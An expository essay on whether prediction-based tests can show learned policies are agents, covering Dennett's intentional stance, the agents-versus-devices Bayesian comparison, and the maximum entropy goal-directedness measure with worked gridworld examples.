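# Whether prediction-based tests can show that learned game-playing and tool-use policies are agents

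## The intentional stance and what a prediction-based test is

A prediction-based test of agency checks whether a system is an agent, meaning something that acts in pursuit of a goal. The tester builds one model that gives the system a goal and another that does not, and the system passes if the goal-based model predicts its behaviour better. The idea comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who by the early 1980s held that having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable as something that has them. Machine learning has revived interest in the idea because it produces programs whose behaviour people can observe at length but whose workings hardly anyone can interpret.

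A chess program might choose its moves with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A club player who knows nothing about the weights can predict much of the program's play by assuming that it is trying to win. For example, the player can predict that it will recapture a knight and won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it. Someone who had only the weights, written out on paper, could predict almost nothing. Does the club player's success make the program an agent, or does it only show that this assumption is a convenient shortcut for people?

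### Three ways to predict a machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three "stances" from which someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of the keystrokes through the circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody would attempt it, though people do take the physical stance when a computer breaks down or they notice it has no power. From the design stance, the player ignores the physics, assumes that each part works as designed, and follows the program's instructions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock, which almost anyone can predict will ring at the set time without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, however, predicting its behavior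 would require the physical stance.

The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The opponent works out which move would be most rational given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has, and predicts that move. By 1981 Dennett had described a general method. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a first approximation, the predictor assumes that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as errors appear.

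Dennett acknowledged that a prediction from the intentional stance can fail because the predictor misjudges what the machine knows, because the goals do not single out a best move, or because the predictor is a worse chess player than the machine. The last problem has become much worse since 1971. When a program is far stronger than any human, an observer may predict the result of the game with near certainty but predict the next move poorly. Even in ordinary cases, the stance predicts a shortlist of moves. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, and later remarked in a footnote to Dennett (1991), *Real Patterns*, that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. Any fair method of scoring these predictions must therefore use probabilities.

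The stance can also attribute attitudes more specific than a wish to win. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many layers of explicit representation, but nothing in them amounted to "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other things. So an attribution can help predict a program's play even when nothing in the code corresponds to it, and someone who looks inside a program for the goal that predicts its play may not find it written down.

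### What a perfect physicist would miss

A prediction from the intentional stance can be accurate but useless. Suppose we treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because this gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A goal-based account must therefore improve on a plainer account that was already available, and every later test has kept this requirement.

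The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians who know all the physics and can compute every human movement particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to us. It seems that to them we would not be believers at all, and that we count as believers only because our own minds are too limited to predict behavior that way.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone. They fail to see that countless other finger movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have been a way of ordering 500 shares. He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an earthling. They watch a woman answer the telephone, and the earthling gathers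 from her side of the call that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and will pick up some wine. The earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking many physical details, such as the car's braking at an intersection five miles away, and the earthling's performance looks like magic to him.

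To sort finger movements into those that count as placing the order and those that don't, even a Martian who can compute anything needs some description of what the first group has in common, and the short description is the intentional one. One might object that he lacks only a convenient label, since he could also compute what would have happened under every other finger movement. I don't find the objection convincing, because he would still need that description to sort the movements.

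*Real Patterns* defines a pattern in terms of data compression. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Dennett illustrates this with six rectangles of 900 dots, each produced by a program that draws five black bars and adds random noise, ranging from almost none to enough to hide the bars completely. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, the message "five bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter. The saving shrinks gradually as the noise grows, and disappears when the noise hides the bars completely. With a quarter of the dots flipped, standard information theory still allows a code of about 730 bits, plus the few needed to describe the bars.

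He applies this to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Nothing in that world is hidden or random, so an observer taking the physical stance can predict it perfectly. The moving shapes that the rule produces can also be built into a general-purpose computer of something like ten trillion cells, which could run a chess program. An observer who guesses what the configuration is doing can predict it by working out White's best move instead of calculating the cells. This forecast is riskier, since the chess program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes vastly less work, even though the observer already knows all the physics.

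### Relative to an observer, or there to be found

These writings support two readings, and Dennett never quite gave up either. In 1971 he wrote that a thing counts as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who wants to predict its behavior, which suggests that agency depends on the observer. Ten years later he was discouraging that reading, and held that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work if they did is a matter of fact.

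Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, leans towards the view that agency depends on the observer. He treats attributing agency as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power in a given context. His example is a slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze. A control theorist writes feedback equations for it, a developmental biologist describes goal-directed behaviour spread over many parts, and a computer scientist describes an optimisation procedure with no agent in it. Hallgren holds that each description predicts well in some circumstances and that none is simply wrong.

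The reading on which patterns are real also allows more than one pattern. In *Real Patterns*, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret the same woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. Their interpretations mostly agree but occasionally conflict, even over whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise, and both make money in the long run. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. This claim is much stronger than saying that the same facts can be expressed in two notations, as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

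*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) challenges the compression criterion. It argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's picture of a high-level model as a compressed version of the fine-grained behaviour underneath, and so undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The chess player in the Game of Life shows why one might worry. Knowing White's best move does not let us recover the state of ten trillion cells, so the chess description is a real saving only once somebody has decided that moves are what to predict. The observer makes that choice and also chooses which descriptions to compare. Once both are fixed, which description does better no longer depends on anyone's choice. I think this is the most that either reading can give a tester, and it is enough for a usable test.

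Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs (that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on) and fewer desires. But he points out that little ties those beliefs to rooms and boilers, since the same device attached to different equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We could enrich the device with an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, some geography from which it can infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit it, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no point at which a mere device turns into a believer. If he is right, a test with only a yes-or-no result imposes a cutoff on a matter of degree.

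Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter requirement for attributing wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he observes that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory cues, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food. The thermostat fails this requirement because it has one way of registering cold and one response to it, so a mechanical account covers exactly the same cases as saying that it wants 65 degrees.

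Some discipline like this is necessary because people see agents very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the Heider–Simmel animation, in which viewers saw a few moving triangles and circles as characters involved in pursuit, conflict and fear. The paper also distinguishes between describing a system as if it had goals or memory and establishing whether it has the capacities those words suggest.

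### Policies, rewards and goals

The game-playing and software-using programs in question are policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action, given the current situation or the history of situations. Here the rule is usually a trained neural network. The chess program takes a position, perhaps with the moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for every legal move.

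There are two main ways to train a policy network. In supervised learning, the network is trained on examples that include the answers, such as a million positions paired with the moves that strong players chose. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives those moves a high probability. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right move. The program plays and receives a number called the reward, perhaps 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the choices that led to higher reward more likely. Either method can produce a strong player, and both produce the same kind of object.

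Reward is a signal that engineers use during training, and the policy can keep playing without it once training stops. In these tests, a utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer attributes to the system as its goal. The two may coincide, but they don't have to. A network that learned chess by imitation never received a reward for winning, yet an observer might predict its moves very well by attributing to it a preference for winning. A network that was rewarded for winning may have picked up habits, such as bringing its queen out early, that an observer could predict better using a different ranking of outcomes.

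Planning means choosing an action by computing the consequences of possible future actions and comparing them. Many chess programs do this explicitly, with a search procedure that tries out lines of play. A network may instead turn a position into a move in a single pass, and it is hard to tell from the moves whether it does anything similar internally. An enormous lookup table could in principle play the same moves without planning.

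Calling a program an "agent" doesn't imply that it has goals, although the field's vocabulary can make the question look settled. Reinforcement learning textbooks call whatever does the learning "the agent" and everything else "the environment", which is a convention for labelling the two halves of a diagram. The label "agent" applies as much to a program that picks moves at random and never improves as to a world champion.

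### The four parts of a test

Every prediction-based test needs a record of behaviour, an agent model, a rival model and a score.

The record is the set of situations and actions used to compare the models' predictions, such as chess positions with the move the program played in each. The agent model contains a utility function, or a family of them to choose from, and an assumption about what the system knows and how reliably it picks good actions. The assumption about reliability matters because a model that assumes perfect play cannot account for even one blunder.

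The agent model must predict the system better than a rival model does. The rival may be pure chance or, as in the first formal version of the test, a device model, which describes the system as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs with no goal. The verdict depends heavily on the choice of rival. Modeling a lectern as wanting to stay where it is predicts its position far better than a model in which furniture moves at random, but no better than one in which the lectern stays put. At the other extreme, the tester could use an exact copy of the chess network as the rival. Nobody can predict the network's moves by reading its weights, but a computer can run them, and no account of the network's goals will predict its move probabilities better than the copy does. Dennett accepted the general point that physical predictions trump design predictions, which trump intentional ones, though he added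 that they usually require an impractical amount of computation. For the agent model ever to win, the test must therefore restrict the rivals or penalize them for complexity.

The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Suppose a position allows thirty legal moves. A rival model based only on the rules gives each move a probability of 1/30, and its log loss, with logarithms to base 2, is 4.9 whatever the program plays. An agent model that narrows the options by ninety per cent, as Dennett's chess player does, might put 30 per cent on each of three good moves and spread the remaining 10 per cent over the other 27. Its log loss is 1.7 if the program plays one of the three and 8.1 if it plays anything else. Over many such positions, the agent model has the lower average log loss if the program chooses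 one of the three more than half the time. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which helps distinguish a model that captures a real regularity from one that is merely appealing.

Log loss also measures compression. Summed over a record in base 2, it is very nearly the number of bits needed to transmit the record using the model, so a lower total means a shorter message. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* uses the same mathematics to connect Dennett's compressible patterns to Bayesian inference. The connection runs through the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. This principle is one way to penalize a rival model for its complexity, since a copy of the network predicts very well but its weights add to the total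 length.

A chess program and a chess player are both mechanisms, so a prediction-based test does not decide between agent and mechanism. It may compare two descriptions of one mechanism to find which captures its behaviour more economically. Or it may test whether the mechanism represents outcomes and chooses between them or goes straight from input to output. Dennett separated these questions for human beings. He thought it confirmed beyond scepticism that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. He considered it a separate empirical claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour, and he thought the reasons for believing this were "not overwhelming".

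## Comparing an agent model with a device model

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares an agent model with a device model by how well each predicts a system's recorded behaviour. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, to calculate the probability, for a particular observer, that the system is an agent and not a device.

An agent model describes a system by a goal, while a device model describes it by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas a goal of reaching the ground leaves the shape of the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

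### Two mixtures and a posterior

Suppose that a system receives one input and produces one output at each step. Write x for the whole sequence of inputs and y for the whole sequence of outputs. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so the device model is a weighted average over many devices, called a mixture:

P(y | x, device) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

Here d is one device, and d(y | x) is the probability it gives to the outputs y when the inputs are x. The weight w_d is the observer's prior probability for that device, meaning how plausible it seemed before the system did anything. Σ means a sum over all the devices, and the weights sum to 1. As the record grows, devices that predicted badly count for less in the mixture's next prediction.

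The agent model is a mixture over goals, each of them a utility function u. To get predictions from a goal, the observer first calculates how valuable each action would be:

V(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, a′) ]

V(h, a) is the value of taking action a after the history h. The history one step later is h′, and a′ is the system's next action. E is the average over everything the environment might do, and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The best actions have the highest value.

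Real systems make mistakes, so the model includes an error rate, ε. If k of the A available actions tie for best, each of those has probability (1 − ε)/k, and each of the others has probability ε/(A − k). The observer doesn't know the error rate either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1. When a single action is best at every step, and the system picks it m times out of T, the average comes to

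π_u(y | x) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, m) × 1/(A − 1)^(T − m)

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from T. Ties lower the figure, because the model has to divide its bet among the tied actions. The agent mixture is then

P(y | x, agent) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

with w_u as the prior weight of each goal. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

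P(agent | x, y) = P(y | x, agent) / [ P(y | x, agent) + P(y | x, device) ]

This is the posterior, the probability of "agent" after seeing the record. The probability of "device" is one minus the posterior, since the calculation includes only these two options. The posterior depends only on the gap between the two log losses. The paper uses natural logarithms, so each unit of the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 7 means odds of roughly 1,100 to 1.

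### A triangle in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a gridworld, a maze of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) are fixed in place. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. Under each goal, reaching its balloon is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. They computed the best moves from every cell for each goal in advance and gave them to the agent model.

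The device model had much less to go on. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 possible contexts and about 10^14 rules that assign one move to each. Instead of listing the rules, the model keeps a count for each context. If the triangle has been in a context n times and has made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, the probability of those moves is

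3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model multiplies these figures over all the contexts. In effect, it starts out treating the four moves as equally likely and learns a separate habit for each context.

The table gives the log loss of each mixture on each path.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
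| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | Device |
| Direct route to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals, with a model that allows it | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, with a model that doesn't | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

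Circling is easy for the device model to predict because the same turn always follows the same direction. A tight loop would visit four contexts about six times each, and the counting formula then gives a loss of about 18, close to the experimental result. None of the four goals explains circling, and the agent mixture predicts it worse than blind guessing, which would give a loss of 34.7 over 25 steps.

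The wall-following path is less clear-cut than its gap of 17.24 suggests. Orseau and colleagues concede that an onlooker might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but reply that a simple rule, to turn when there is a wall ahead, removes the appearance of purpose. The experiment doesn't test the onlooker's hypothesis, because avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals. It shows only that the device model does better than the hypothesis that the triangle wants a balloon.

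The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent model still predicted it better than the device model. The losses imply that the agent model gave the triangle's actual move a probability of about 0.34 on a typical step, compared with 0.28 for the device model and 0.25 for random guessing. Over 66 steps, this small advantage multiplies to odds of about 98,000 to 1 in favor of the agent model. The posterior for an agent model can therefore be very close to 1 even if the model predicts each move rather badly.

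A high device posterior can also mislead, as the random path shows. The path's device posterior is 0.92, but a model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would have had a loss of 138.6, lower than either mixture's. Neither mixture had found any pattern. The device mixture came out ahead because it gave slightly less probability to patterns that weren't there, and the posterior had to be divided between the two mixtures.

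On the path where the goal changes, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. A model that assumes one fixed goal has to treat a long stretch of this path as error. Orseau and colleagues therefore tried a second agent model, in which the goal at step t changes with probability 1/(t + 1). If the system never changes its goal, allowing for changes adds little to the loss, at most ln(t + 1) by step t, or about 4.6 after 100 steps.

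Changing the observer's assumption about how steady an agent's goals are reverses the verdict. With equal priors, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device under the fixed-goal model, but more than a hundred trillion to one that it is an agent under the switching model. The triangle's moves and the device model are the same in both comparisons.

The switching model also estimates how probable each goal is as the triangle moves. Between steps 3 and 19, the path was evidence against the magenta balloon, especially after the triangle entered a corridor at about step 10, but it did not yet show which of the other balloons the triangle was heading for. So the evidence can fit a goal-seeking system long before it shows what the goal is.

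### How the choice of rival decides the verdict

An example shows how much the comparison depends on the rival model. The arithmetic uses the paper's formulas but does not come from the paper. Suppose the triangle makes twelve identical moves in a row down a long corridor, all in the same context. For exactly one of the four balloons, each of these moves is the only best move.

The agent model for that balloon only has to learn the error rate. It gives the first move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on up to 12/13, and the product of these is 1/13. The balloon had a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the twelve moves a probability of at least 1/52, or 0.019. The other three goals could only add to this. The device model has to learn which of four moves the triangle makes in this context. It gives the first move 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and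 so on up to 12/15, and the product is 6/2730, or 0.0022. The posterior for "agent" is 0.019/(0.019 + 0.0022), which is about 0.90.

Suppose another observer has seen many rolling balls and clockwork toys, and so gives half of the device prior to the rule "always repeat the last move". This rule predicts all twelve moves with certainty, so the device mixture now gives them a probability of slightly over 1/2, and the posterior for "agent" falls to about 0.04.

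The first observer's class of devices already included the second observer's rule, but the first observer spread the prior so evenly over possible habits that the rule had almost no weight. The comparison therefore depends on the prior as well as on which devices the tester allowed, and a very large class of devices can still be a weak rival. For example, the class of devices that react to their exact position in the maze includes a perfect copy of every route. With an even prior, it would still predict a single trip no better than chance, because the triangle would be meeting each position for the first time and the model would have learned nothing about it.

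Singling out "repeat the last move" could seem unfair to the agent model. That model can be given the same advantage by putting half of its prior on agents that never make a mistake. If both models are adjusted this way, the posterior for "agent" is about 0.21. None of these priors is obviously neutral, and the choice among them reflects what the observer already believes about things that move down corridors.

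In this example, the observers disagree more as they see more data. After a hundred identical moves, the first observer's posterior for "agent" is 0.998 and the second's is 0.005. By then they predict the next move almost equally well, and both expect the triangle to keep going. More of the same behaviour cannot settle their disagreement, but a fork in the corridor might, since the balloon-seeker should turn towards its balloon.

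Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The corridor example partly supports them, since nobody should quote the 0.90 without the device class and the prior, though anyone who has both can check the figure. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) separately questions whether agents and non-agents form two distinct classes.

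### Priors over every possible program

*Agents and Devices* considers including every device that a computer program can describe, so that the observer doesn't have to choose among them. It uses a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, in which a device whose shortest description takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple devices start with much more weight than complicated ones.

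Under this universal prior, if an ℓ-bit program d* captures the system's behaviour, the mixture gives the record at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that d* gives it. The mixture's total log loss in base 2 therefore exceeds that of d* by at most ℓ bits, however long the record is. A rule such as "always repeat the last move" has a very short program, so the mixture would learn it almost immediately.

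The guarantee implies that the device mixture can imitate agents, because a program can describe an agent that plans. The program needs a general part, which works out the best actions for any goal, and a specific part, which states the goal. If the general part is c bits long, then for every agent with a goal of ℓ(u) bits, the device class contains a copy with a description of about c + ℓ(u) bits. If the agent mixture weights each goal by 2^(−ℓ(u)), the device mixture never falls more than about c bits behind it.

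No behaviour, however purposeful or prolonged, can therefore raise the odds for "agent" above about 2^c to 1. How much this limit matters depends on the programming language in which the observer measures length. If a planner takes a thousand bits to write, the limit is too high to affect anything. In a language that has planning almost built in, c might be 3 bits, and the posterior for "agent" could never go above 8/9. Orseau and colleagues note that the prior's influence on the device mixture's predictions soon fades as the record grows, but the limit on the odds remains because it comes from comparing two mixtures that end up making nearly the same predictions.

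The universal prior also poses a practical problem because no computer can calculate it exactly. The paper partly addresses both problems with the speed prior, a computable variant that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. A device that contains a planner is short but slow, because it has to compute the consequences of many possible actions before every move. The speed prior assigns such a device a lower probability because of this extra computation, and an agent description can then become clearly more probable.

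Running time matters to an observer with limited computing power, though it would not matter to Nozick's Martians. Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could also tailor the prior to a particular observer's knowledge and computing power.

But the speed prior tilts the comparison toward agents. It penalizes the device model for computing time but doesn't penalize the agent model for planning time, because the formula for V uses the best actions without counting the time needed to find them. Orseau and colleagues warn that if every device can also be written as an agent with a suitable goal, "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest lowering the weight of each goal from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)), so that a 50-bit goal is weighted as if it were 100 bits long. This hand-set penalty depends on the length of the goal rather than on planning time, and a short goal such as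 winning at chess can require a huge amount of planning. They give no argument that doubling is the right correction, and their experiments used neither the universal prior nor the speed prior.

### From scripted paths to trained policies

The experiments also used no trained policy. The experimenter chose the triangle's sequence of moves, so the results show that the calculation sorts a handful of designed paths roughly as a person would expect. Orseau and colleagues did not compare its classifications with human judgements, though they thought doing so would be informative. They mention the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a system that is strongly tempting to describe as an agent, but they did not run the calculation on it.

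Comparing the two models on Go or chess would be much harder than on the maze. The agent model needs the best actions for each candidate goal, and nobody can compute those exactly for either game. A tester would have to use a strong program's estimates instead, so some moves recorded as mistakes would actually be errors in the estimates. A device model with only two dozen contexts could not adequately model a network that reads the whole board. A fair device class would have to include other networks, with a defensible prior over them.

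Nobody seems to have published such a test of a trained deep policy. The closest attempt is probably that of Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, who point out that Orseau and colleagues had tested only small gridworlds. They imagine producing a policy in two ways. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The other is to choose every action at random. Their score is the ratio

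G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

where π is the policy under test. With equal priors, this is the agent-to-device odds again, with random action tables in place of the device mixture. That rival is weak, as Xu and Rivera partly acknowledge when they call it a rough approximation and the original definition more elegant. They also define a stricter score, which asks whether a policy looks optimal for a sparse reward, one that is close to zero almost everywhere, as opposed to a reward spread over all states.

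A classifier, a program trained to tell the two sources of policies apart, estimates the ratio. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that were optimal for some reward did this less often than random policies. When the worlds had less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which made them hard to tell from random ones.

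Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a small standard game in which a program drives a taxi around a grid to pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. This time the policies came from reinforcement learning, but they were tables with an entry for each pairing of 500 states and six actions, not deep networks. The classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, and they rated policies trained on the game's ordinary reward as strongly reward-driven.

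To check what the classifiers had learned, Xu and Rivera compared policies that used a search procedure with the tables they started from. They expected the search policies to score higher, but the scores were about the same or less decisive. In policies that sometimes stayed put, randomly replacing about half of those actions with moves raised the scores. Changing 70 to 80 actions at random left the taxi stuck in loops but hardly changed the scores. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays in one state. They describe these experiments as inconclusive, which seems right, because a taxi that could no longer deliver its passenger should have looked less like an agent.

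In a different kind of experiment, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, to match either every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text or only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it runs, even on a second set of mathematics problems. The classifier detected how dense the training signal had been, but it did not predict what the model would do. The paper assumes that a model trained on a sparse signal has a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard criticise it for this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores behaviour by comparing a model's performance on a task with what its measured capabilities would allow, but it does not test a device model as an alternative.

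## Scoring how strongly a policy pursues a goal

The posterior in *Agents and Devices* does not measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. Given a long enough record, it can approach 1 both for a mouse that runs to the cheese eight times in ten and for one that does so every time, as long as the agent model predicts each mouse better than the device model does. If agency is a matter of degree, as Dennett thought, a tester needs a score that distinguishes the two mice.

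*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG uses an unusual agent model, based on a utility function, and measures how much better it predicts a policy's actions than the rival model, pure chance. The record is the policy itself or a sample of its runs, and the score is the difference in log loss between the two models.

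### The most random policy that does this well

A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse notices which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The tester hypothesizes that the mouse wants the cheese, and so scores getting it as +1 and missing it as −1.

This hypothesis doesn't yet give a probability for each move, because it doesn't specify how good the mouse is at getting what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues derive the probabilities using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. The principle is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies one's assumptions. Here the only assumption is how much utility the policy earns on average. For each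 average utility that is achievable in the environment, the agent model therefore contains the most random policy that earns it. A less random policy would include some extra habit, such as a preference for turning left, that wanting cheese does not imply.

In the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where the policy sees the current state and picks an action, each of these policies has the same form:

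π_β(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is called the soft-optimal policy, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the better actions become more likely, and at infinity the policy takes only the best ones. When β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones.

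When there are several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the policy will do later, and a soft-optimal policy will not always do the best thing later. The calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ u + (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here u is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state, and E averages over what the environment might do. The term with the logarithm is a softened maximum. For a large β it is close to the value of the best next action, and for a smaller positive β it is also higher when there are many good actions to choose from.

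Orseau and colleagues gave an agent a single error rate, under which all its wrong moves are equally likely. Under a soft-optimal policy with a positive β, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This seems to describe most chess players better, since they play a slightly inferior move far more often than they give away a queen.

The score uses whichever β predicts the policy best:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A) ) ]

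The average is over what happens when the policy π acts, the sum is over its decisions, and A is the number of actions available at each decision.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is ln 2, about 0.69, because the soft-optimal policy then also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

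MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. Each run multiplies the odds that the policy is goal-directed by about 1.2 on average for the first mouse and by 2 for the perfect mouse. After twenty runs, the odds are about 47 to 1 for the first mouse and a million to 1 for the perfect mouse. The score adds up over decisions, so its maximum is higher in longer tasks, and scores from different environments are not directly comparable.

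Fitting β also removes an arbitrary choice of units. A utility function that assigns +2 and −2 describes the same goal as one that assigns +1 and −1. If the tester fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's average log probability would be −0.13 with the smaller numbers and −0.018 with the larger ones, so the mouse would appear to pursue the same goal more strongly with the larger numbers. When the tester fits β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and does not change the score.

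MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, so it can't replace a comparison with a device model. A thermostat that always switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the highest possible score for a utility function over the room's temperature. A high MEG score shows only that a goal predicts the behaviour well, and a simple rule may predict it equally well.

### Why the worst policy scores as high as the best

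A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.2 also scores 0.19, and one that always runs away from it scores 0.69. This is because the tester can use a negative β, which predicts a cheese-avoider as accurately as a positive β predicts a cheese-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. Getting checkmated as fast as possible in every game requires a good deal of knowledge about chess, so a program that did this would not plausibly be losing by chance.

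Still, a tester who reads "highly goal-directed with respect to winning" will probably not picture this program. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the policy earns less utility than random play, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

### Finding the score, and finding the goal

If the tester already has a utility function, the only unknown is β. The algorithm picks a starting β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares its average utility with that of the real policy. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers β if the real policy does worse. The 0.8 mouse earns 0.6 on average. A soft-optimal policy with β = 0 earns 0, so β rises until it reaches ln 2, where the soft-optimal policy also earns 0.6. There is only one peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a false one. For a perfect policy the best β is infinite, so the algorithm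 can only approach the true score.

The tester often does not know the goal. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network that assigns a number to each state, and they adjust its weights along with β. When β is positive, each adjustment raises the utility of states that the real policy visits more often than the soft-optimal policy does. This search can miss the best-fitting goal, so the result is a lower bound on the score. The tester also has to choose what the utility function may depend on. It should not depend on the policy's own actions, because a ranking of actions could fit any deterministic policy perfectly.

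They tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A policy starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind carries the policy one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

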